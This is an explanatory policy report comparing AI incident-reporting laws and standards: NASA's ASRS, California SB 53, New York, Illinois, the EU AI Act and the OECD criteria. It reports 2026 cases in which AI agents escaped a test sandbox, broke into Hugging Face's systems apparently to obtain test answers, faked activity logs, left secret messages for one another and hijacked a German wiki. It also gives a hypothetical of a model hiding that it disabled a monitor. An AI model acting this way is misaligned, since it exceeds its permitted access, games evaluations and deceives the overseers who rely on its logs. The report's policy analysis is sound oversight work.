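The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976 and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA pays for ASRS, but NASA runs it and has no power over anyone's licence. Air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can also file reports.

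Two analysts with aviation experience screen each report, looking first for hazards that need urgent action. They can alert the FAA, or others who could fix the problem, without identifying the reporter. They also match reports of the same event, such as a pilot's and a controller's, and select some reports for fuller analysis. If an account is unclear, they may phone the reporter.

NASA then sends back the part of the form with the reporter's name and contact details, stamped with the date as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. It also removes or generalises details that could identify the flight, such as the airline and the exact date. The public database gives the month and a broad period of the day.

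A phone call can clarify the reporter's account, but NASA does not check it against radar data or flight recorders. It therefore warns that nobody has corroborated the reports and that their number can't show how common a problem is. If the reports are true, they show only the minimum number of times the problem occurred.

Reporters get two kinds of legal protection. Federal rules prohibit the FAA from using an ASRS report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation but will normally waive the fine or licence suspension. To qualify for the waiver, the pilot must have filed a report within ten days, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation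 during the previous five years.

The waiver gives pilots a personal reason to report near misses that no law requires them to disclose. It probably also affects which mistakes they report. Pilots have more to gain from reporting a mistake that someone else may have noticed, such as straying from an altitude assigned by a controller, than one that left no trace.

### Confidentiality and later checking

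Suppose a pilot reports that the autopilot flew through the altitude a controller had assigned. NASA removes the pilot's name and publishes the account. Months later the airline examines the flight recorder and finds that the pilot had entered the wrong altitude.

The airline can't be sure which ASRS record describes its flight, and NASA can no longer phone the pilot. If the pilot sends in a correction, analysts may have no reliable way to match it to the first report. The correction could then become a second record, and the first would still list the autopilot as the cause. In NHTSA's data, the company would correct the same mistake under the original Report ID.

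Removing names also limits the harm from such errors, because a false record can't do much damage to a pilot or airline it doesn't identify. For researchers, the harm depends on how they use the record. One wrong account among hundreds matters little if they are looking for ideas about how crews misunderstand an autopilot. But to find out whether a particular model of autopilot is faulty, they need evidence that ASRS doesn't collect.

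AI reports would be harder to anonymize than pilot reports. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so a distinctive failure might identify the company and even the team. An analyst might have to remove so much detail that other developers could learn nothing from the report.

An AI reporting system could reduce the loss by checking more before it removes names. An analyst could examine the logs while the reporter is still reachable, then publish a label showing whether the logs supported the account, whether a second person had reported the same event, or whether nobody had checked. The label would still be useful after the name was removed. The system could also keep names for a year in case new evidence appeared, but a court might order it to hand them over. NASA can make a stronger promise of confidentiality because it no longer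 has a name to disclose once it has returned the identification slip.

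## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents to the state. California knows which company filed each report but keeps the report from the public, whereas NASA protects pilots by not keeping a record of their names. New York and Illinois have passed laws with almost the same wording as SB 53.

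The duty to report applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All of them must report incidents, but SB 53 sets fines only for "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A company that only uses someone else's model has no duty to report.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

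A developer has to report only a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

| What happens | Harm needed before it counts |
|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | Harm on a catastrophic scale |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
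| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

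A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights as an incident of the first kind if nobody was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower rules use a second definition, which also covers weight theft that damages property. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't widen the developer's duty to report.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. On the Cal OES form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and says whether it was using the model internally.

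The invented logistics firm's loss of its database would fall far short of this threshold, even if the coding agent had deleted it. Nobody was hurt, the financial loss was nowhere near $1 billion, and the agent did not deceive the company that built it.

### Deception, and tests designed to find it

The fourth kind is the only one that covers an event before it does harm. All of these conditions must hold:

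1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer.
2. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
4. The way it happens demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Suppose a developer's engineers use a new model to maintain the company's software, and the model alters its activity log to hide that it has switched off a monitor. An engineer notices within minutes, and no damage follows. The company would still have to report the event if it met the fourth condition. But if the engineers had set up the situation to test whether the model would tamper with its log, the event would be a demonstration, which the company would not have to report.

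The exclusion makes sense because developers run many such tests, and a duty to report every alarming result could overwhelm Cal OES with reports and give companies a reason to test less. Some of the evidence also becomes public anyway, because large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. Models that a company uses only internally do not trigger this requirement.

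The exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit this sort of deception, so a test of a model's skill at chemistry or hacking doesn't automatically qualify. If a model unexpectedly deceived its developer during a chemistry test, the third condition would be met.

### Checking and correcting a report

Cal OES must review developers' reports. It "may" review reports from the public, so it could leave a warning from an outside researcher unread without breaking the law. SB 53 doesn't define a review, set a deadline for one or give Cal OES a specific power to demand logs. A reviewer might have only a few sentences written by the company and no way to check them.

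The evidence behind an incident report may not survive long enough for anyone to check it. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require reports but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it has no matching rule for incident logs.

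A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report". Carmakers, by contrast, must update several fields of their most serious crash reports when they receive new information. If the engineers in the earlier example found that an employee's script had switched off the monitor, their company could either correct its report to the state or leave the mistake in place.

SB 53 has no procedure for withdrawing a report. A developer could presumably file an amended report explaining that the incident never happened, but Cal OES has no duty to mark the original as void or tell anyone who received a copy. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies.

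False reports are covered only indirectly. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer that does so risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The ban would probably cover a report in which a company knowingly played down a dangerous incident. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. This exemption may protect a company that later discovers a mistake in its report and never corrects it, because the statement was reasonable when the company made it.

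SB 53's rule on false statements doesn't apply to members of the public, and the law sets no penalty if they submit a false report. A malicious report could waste reviewers' time, but it would do less damage to a company's reputation than a false entry in a public database because Cal OES keeps the reports confidential.

### What the public will be able to see

Anyone can submit a report through a portal that Cal OES describes on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers use the same portal to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Both types of report are exempt from California's public records law because, according to the legislature, publishing them could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident.

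From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters reports that the public therefore won't learn which models were involved.

This will be of limited use to researchers studying how AI systems fail. They won't be able to follow an incident from its first report to its correction, compare two companies' accounts or check whether a news story describes a reported incident. Cal OES may also have to leave out technical details that would identify the company involved.

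Readers could also miss corrections filed after a summary is published. Suppose a company reports an incident in November and Cal OES counts it in its January summary. In March, the company finds that its model was not responsible and files an amended report. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to revise the January figure, and readers could not subtract the incident because they would not know which one it was.

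A summary with no incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because it would show only that Cal OES had reviewed no events above a very high threshold. The events of 2026 show that much can still happen below that threshold.

### The 2026 security tests

In mid-2026, OpenAI internally tested how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and ran the models in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be closed off from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

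Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That is easy to understand for three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody was killed or injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's models had escaped from where the company meant to keep them, but a loss of control counts only if it hurts somebody.

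The fourth kind is harder to rule out. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, soon after OpenAI's announcement. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, but might equally have used every available means to solve the task without hiding anything. At that point, nobody outside the company could tell which was true.

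In late August, after Snow had testified, the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. Mission Local reports that they found agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks much more like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring than leaving a sandbox does.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a different reason why OpenAI did not have to report. It says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording doesn't support an exclusion that broad. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it was meant to elicit deception or an attack on a real company, so the third condition was arguably met.

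The remaining question is whether the break-in demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the damage was limited and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to raise the risk. But SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe, and the break-in was such an attack. Lawyers could reasonably disagree, and a company that would rather not report has an incentive to choose the narrower reading.

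Under this threshold, a company also has no duty to tell the state about an incident until someone has established whether the model was deceptive and how dangerous that makes it. A company would normally learn this from an investigation. Arnold and Llerena argue that the purpose of a report is to produce this information.

Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily check, because a company that ignores the law looks the same to them as one with no qualifying incidents.

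OpenAI's voluntary disclosures were far more informative than the four items on California's form would have been. But the company restricted METR and Redwood's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded. A regulator with the power to demand records would not have had to accept those terms.

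### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of a critical safety incident, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, matches California's. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the definition in that law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also matches California's. Neither law would have made the Hugging Face break-in more clearly reportable than it is under California's law.

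The rules for handling reports, which New York sets out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), are also close to California's:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination, or after facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours after facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
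| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Review of developers' reports | Required | Required | Required |
| Review of the public's reports | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Amended report | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Procedure for withdrawing a report | None | None | None |
| Public access to single reports | No | No | No |
| First annual summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

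When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a company gets an alert on 1 March, has enough facts by 4 March for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and finishes its investigation on 20 March. In Illinois its report is due on 7 March. In California the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on 20 March, which would give it until 4 April.

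New York's wording may contain a loophole. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred "or" of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Lawmakers probably meant whichever comes first, but a company might argue that it can choose. Illinois avoided the problem by using only the second test.

Early reports are more likely to be wrong. A company with three days to report will sometimes blame a model for something a person or an ordinary program did. It is therefore odd that New York and Illinois followed California in making amendments to reports optional and added no way to withdraw a report.

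In 2025, New York's lawmakers passed a much wider rule. According to Mondaq, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model autonomously doing something no user had requested. The National Law Review also lists critical failures of technical or administrative controls among the reportable events. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified on both grounds. The state repealed that text in 2026 and replaced it with one closely modelled on California's.

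New York, however, kept more room to improve its rules. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the office that receives the reports can make regulations and consider requiring further information after an incident. It could ask for logs, follow-up reports or a notice that an earlier report was wrong. Its annual summary must also include any changes to the law that it recommends. In California, a state department must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but nobody has to review the definition of an incident.

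Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* sets New York's maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. On 17 November, the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the findings. The audit covers the company's safety framework, which has to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It doesn't directly cover the separate section on reporting them. A good auditor could still discover that a company's staff had no working procedure for recognising an incident, which a state agency couldn't learn from a lack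 of reports.

*Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws and defends their general approach. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a reasonable argument for letting companies write their own safety frameworks, but it depends on the state receiving reports of failures, because without them lawmakers won't know which rules to write next.

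### Proposals for wider reporting

Several groups now want California to collect more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written by a group led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later policy will need. The state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose what they find, and public bodies check their claims. The group argues that California must ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and that the state's early decisions on how to triage this information will shape its handling of risk for years. One member of the group has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic, so its ideas have a good chance of reaching both the people who receive the reports and the people who file them.

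GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that developers report near misses and incidents that happen during training, evaluation and internal use. It calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and a requirement that they plan how to fix the failures. It also suggests testing a safe harbour to protect companies that report early and candidly. This resembles the waiver that encourages pilots to report to NASA, and it would partly address the concern that a wider reporting duty punishes the companies with the best monitoring.

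California's government also wants to expand incident reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety rules in September, and his administration released its recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists expanded reporting alongside independent safety testing, state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. None of the recommendations is law yet, but Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to act quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

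The usual objection from industry is that such laws are too broad. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and tougher bill, in 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. The break-ins of 2026 have made it hard to dismiss the dangers behind the bill as science fiction, as some technology executives had done. The concern about breadth has held up better, and Cal OES partly shares it. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state.

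OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but on 22 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to the commentator Goryachev, it asked for monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Neither request by itself would lower the threshold for reporting an incident to the state.

A wider reporting duty would burden even a willing company. Engineers still trying to contain a model shouldn't have to stop to write a detailed report. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a fuller report once the emergency is over, with periodic reports for less urgent events. This would also allow for facts that emerge later, provided the second report had to correct any errors in the first.

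Other critics object that the laws cover only frontier models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting on openly available models and the agents people build with them. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration of a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another, powered by AI models that anyone can run on their own computer. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models but doesn't require it. The developer of an open model may also be poorly placed to report incidents, because it can't see what happens on other people's machines. A reporting law for such models would have to place the duty on the businesses that use them.

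CalMatters also describes objections that SB 53 leaves out discrimination, disinformation, environmental damage and government systems that wrongly accuse people of fraud. None of the three laws would help a victim of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Adding these harms to SB 53 would probably be a mistake, because an emergency office has little expertise in them and many involve systems far smaller than a frontier model. They need their own reporting channel. For now, most are recorded only if a journalist or a volunteer notices them.

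## The European Union's serious-incident rules

The European Union's AI Act covers some of the harms that the US state laws leave out, including discrimination by systems far smaller than a frontier model. Its main reporting rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, score borrowers or prioritise emergency calls. The provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, which can order dangerous products off the market. Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models.

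### What counts as a serious incident

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the harms below. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act sets the deadlines, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. The interpretations come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

| What the AI system led to | Latest deadline | Interpretation in the draft guidance |
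|---|---|---|
| A death | 10 days | Any death |
| Serious harm to somebody's health | 15 days | Includes a condition that requires a hospital stay |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Includes the loss of essential records that nobody can restore |
| A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days | Only significant interference on a large scale |
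| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | For property, damage that makes it unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price |

The two-day limit also applies to a serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states.

The words "leads to" restrict the definition to harm that has already happened. Providers don't have to report near misses, whereas California's law covers one kind of deception before it causes harm. Excluding near misses fits poorly with the draft guidance's first aim, to create an "early warning system". A report can still protect other people, but only after someone has been harmed.

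The Commission's draft proposes much the same "but-for" test as the AI Incident Database uses for deciding whether an AI system caused a harm. The system can also cause harm through a person, for example when a doctor relies on its faulty analysis of a scan and treats the patient wrongly. But the draft excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, and a provider could invoke this exclusion by blaming the doctor.

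The doctor example is also awkward, because software that analyses scans is normally a medical device. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and separate device rules cover other harms. The draft applies the same restriction to many systems that control water, gas, electricity or road traffic, because other EU laws already require reports of disruptions there. The systems most likely to disrupt critical infrastructure would therefore seldom trigger the two-day deadline for reporting such disruptions. Article 73 does not cover cars or aircraft, so it would not have applied to either of the Tesla crashes in Texas.

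Article 73 is most useful for harms that have no older reporting system. The draft's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. An algorithm like the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would probably qualify too. Someone would still have to notice the pattern of discrimination, because rejected applicants see only their own rejection.

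### A duty that exists mostly on paper

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July and left that date unchanged, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys. Until then, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. The delay also covers the duty of deployers, the organisations that use a system, to tell the provider about a serious incident.

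Many high-risk systems will stay exempt even after those dates, because the AI Act will apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. According to the law's preamble, whether a system counts as already on the market depends on when the provider sold the first unit of that model. A company could launch a recruitment program in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to new customers for years without having to report serious incidents. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

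The AI Act required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the public could comment on the draft and a reporting template until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. Web searches returned no final version, so the guidance seems to have remained a draft for more than a year. Parts of the draft have an ellipsis in brackets where an example or a definition should be.

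The postponement gives the Commission time to fix these gaps before many companies depend on the guidance. It also means Europe will collect very few reports about high-risk systems while companies are adopting AI quickly.

### When the suspected cause turns out to be wrong

A provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or found that one is reasonably likely. If somebody has died, a suspicion is enough. The provider may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

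These rules are sensible for an uncertain situation, but their wording leaves some room for delay. The 15 days run from when the provider becomes aware of the "serious incident", and an event counts as one only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider that had known about an injury for weeks could argue that it became aware of a serious incident only when it found the link to its AI system. The final guidance should make clear that the period starts when the provider learns of the harm and has some reason to connect it with the system.

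The logistics firm's coding agent is probably not a high-risk system, so this section uses a different invented case. In January 2028 a company starts selling a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and an ambulance service buys it.

1. On 1 March a man with chest pain dies after waiting an hour for an ambulance. The crew's screen had shown his call as low priority. The service tells the provider the same day.
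2. The provider suspects that its system ranked the call wrongly. It has to report immediately, and by 11 March at the latest. It sends an incomplete report on 3 March.
3. The authority must immediately notify the European Commission. It also has until 10 March to take appropriate measures, which could include restricting the system.
4. On 24 March the provider finds from its logs that the AI system had ranked the call as urgent. An older program without any AI had lost the ranking on its way to the crew.

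The provider must still send the authority a complete report, where it would naturally say that its system was not responsible. Article 73 contains no procedure for withdrawing the report or marking it as void, and it doesn't expressly require the authority to tell the Commission that the suspected link was wrong. The draft guidance doesn't address corrections or withdrawals either. The Commission could therefore still have a death attributed to AI in its files after the authority had learned that the system was not responsible.

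The outcome would be less certain if the provider had believed its first report was complete. Article 73 requires a complete report after an incomplete one, but has no explicit rule for a complete report that later proves wrong. The provider must investigate the incident and cooperate with the authority, so it would probably have to share the logs if asked. It would have less reason to volunteer a correction that made its product look worse, for instance if it had first blamed the older program and then found a fault in its own system.

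Europe's drug regulators can already nullify a report without erasing it, and AI authorities could copy this method. The complete report should state whether the link has been confirmed or disproved, or is still uncertain, and the correction should go to everyone who received the original. The authority should also keep the first account. In the ambulance case, that account describes a real death and a dangerous handover between two programs, even though the death was not an AI incident.

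An authority should also be careful about accepting that a link between an AI system and an incident has been disproved, because the provider does the investigating and has an interest in concluding that somebody else's software was at fault.

### Who investigates, and who finds out

The AI Act protects evidence better than the US state laws do. A provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The European Commission's draft gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples. The provider doesn't need the authorities' permission, so it can still repair a dangerous system quickly.

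Under the draft guidance, a deployer has 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident and must also inform the authorities. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. A deployer such as an ambulance service would then have to investigate software it did not write, possibly without access to the relevant logs.

A report normally goes to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. If the report concerns fundamental rights, that authority must inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality commissions. Under the Digital Omnibus, these bodies can also request documents through that authority.

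A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model usually reports incidents instead to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The AI Office must then pass the information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. For example, if a US company with a representative in Ireland sells a recruitment system that discriminates against applicants in Portugal, the AI Office must tell Ireland's authority. This rule doesn't require it to tell Portugal's, though it could and probably would.

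Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish the reports, or even an annual summary like those planned in California, New York and Illinois. When the AI Office finds that a company broke the rules, or makes a company's promises binding, it must publish the decision and name the company. Researchers will learn about some of the cases that ended in enforcement, but they may learn nothing about incidents that companies reported promptly and resolved, although those reports could be more useful to other developers.

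### Separate rules for the most capable models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Providers of these models have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

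The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more precise deadlines. It has the same limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for the corresponding harms and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories.

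The code also deals better with changing facts. The company sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the company learned from its logs in the third week that the model was not at fault, it would have a fixed date by which to correct its first account. However, Commitment 9, the part of the code on serious incidents, has no procedure for withdrawing a report.

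The Commission published a template for serious-incident reports in November 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law-firm network act legal, explains that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The same is true of US reports on medical devices. Because one event can lead to many reports, each report needs a label for its stage and a shared incident number so that analysts count the event only once.

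An early test of these rules came in 2026. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and reported it to the Commission. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson refused to say when the report had arrived. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

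It also isn't clear which deadline applied. The agents stole nothing, and nobody had shown any measurable harm. Taking over somebody else's website is arguably a serious cybersecurity breach whatever the agents do there, but a company could reasonably disagree.

The break-in at Hugging Face also raised the question of whether the reporting duty covers unreleased models. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable and note that OpenAI told the AI Office, but they warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and ties the reporting duty to market access. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released, but Arnold and Llerena note that agents built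 on GPT-5.6 Sol, a second frontier model, also took part. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that it did not have to report the incident to the AI Office.

The exemption for testing may be the most serious gap in the European rules, because companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is doubtful whether an accidental escape from a sandbox counts as such a test. A better rule would end the exemption as soon as a model affects an outside party.

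The AI Office can demand documents and commission independent evaluations, so the Commission doesn't have to rely only on what companies volunteer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred and where they affected the EU, which suggests that the reports had not given it a full picture. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

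### Should companies have to report near misses?

After the Hugging Face break-in, Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web, "We got lucky this time." Her remark is a good argument for reporting near misses, because regulators can learn almost as much from a model's escape that happens to do little damage as from a disaster.

Authorities also lose evidence when only harmful incidents have to be reported. If failures of high-risk AI systems followed the same pattern as the hospital incidents that Wei and Heim cite, authorities would hear about very few of them. Nobody knows whether they follow that pattern, since a system that ranks CVs, for example, is very different from a hospital ward.

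Outside AI, EU law already requires operators of essential services to report incidents that could significantly disrupt those services, even if no disruption occurred. Under the EU's main cybersecurity law, these operators send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. A similar sequence for AI would fit Arnold and Llerena's suggestion of a short notice first and a fuller report later.

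The burden could still be heavy. The draft guidance lists misclassifications and temporary downtime as examples of incidents or malfunctions. These happen constantly, and almost any of them could have caused serious harm in different circumstances. The Commission argues that limiting reports to serious incidents keeps authorities from receiving information that requires no action. Many authorities would struggle even with a modest number of reports. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, wrote in July that most member states were not on track to set up their authorities by the August deadline.

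The authority must also act within seven days of each report about a high-risk system. If near misses came through the same channel, staff would spend time on thousands of harmless errors while urgent cases waited. Companies with good monitoring would report the most near misses and might look the most dangerous, as carmakers with good monitoring do in the US crash data.

The EU should therefore start with general-purpose models. Few companies make models with systemic risk, they already send reports to one office, and a single failure could affect many countries. These companies should have to report any event in which a model gets into an outsider's systems without permission, or in which only luck or outside intervention prevents a serious incident. For high-risk systems, which include products from many small firms, a periodic summary of near misses would cost much less than individual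 reports. Regulators would lose detail, and some companies would undercount, but an authority could still see, for example, that one recruitment program needed far more corrections than its rivals, and ask for the logs.

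## Proposed reporting standards: the OECD criteria, ISO/IEC 25870 and the CSET design

A company that sells the same AI system in California and France may have to describe one failure on two different forms, and volunteer databases use different fields from either. Several groups have proposed common formats so that researchers can combine the reports. They have focused mostly on what a first report should contain, and much less on what happens when it turns out to be wrong.

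### The OECD's 29 criteria

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's proposal in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible criteria from the AI Incident Database and three OECD projects: a news monitor, a portal of product recalls and a scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of these sources, then added 19 to fill important gaps.

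A reporter has to complete seven of the 29:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system is related to it;
- the reporter's own details, including their relation to the incident;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- type of harm.

Reporters can say whether they work for the developer, use the system, suffered the harm or know about the incident in some other way. This lets researchers separate a company's account of its own product from a victim's. Supporting material can be text, links or uploaded files. The framework doesn't rate the strength of this evidence, so a court judgment and a blurry screenshot both meet the requirement.

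The framework has no field for recording doubt. For the AI system's role, reporters choose from options such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error". In the invented logistics case, the employee who suspected the coding agent would probably choose "direct cause" and could express uncertainty only in the description, where software would have trouble finding it. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, the framework's supporters told standards bodies that it does not aim to prove cause and effect, so the chosen option is best read as the reporter's opinion. A second field with the choices "suspected", "established" and "ruled out" would make this clear.

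The date, the country, the developer and the name of the AI system are all optional. People who don't know these details can still file a report, but duplicates are hard to find. If the employee and the firm both reported the deletion and completed only the seven required fields, an editor might have no reliable way to match the two reports. Perset and colleagues let authorities make more fields compulsory. Requiring an answer but accepting "unknown" would be better than leaving these fields optional.

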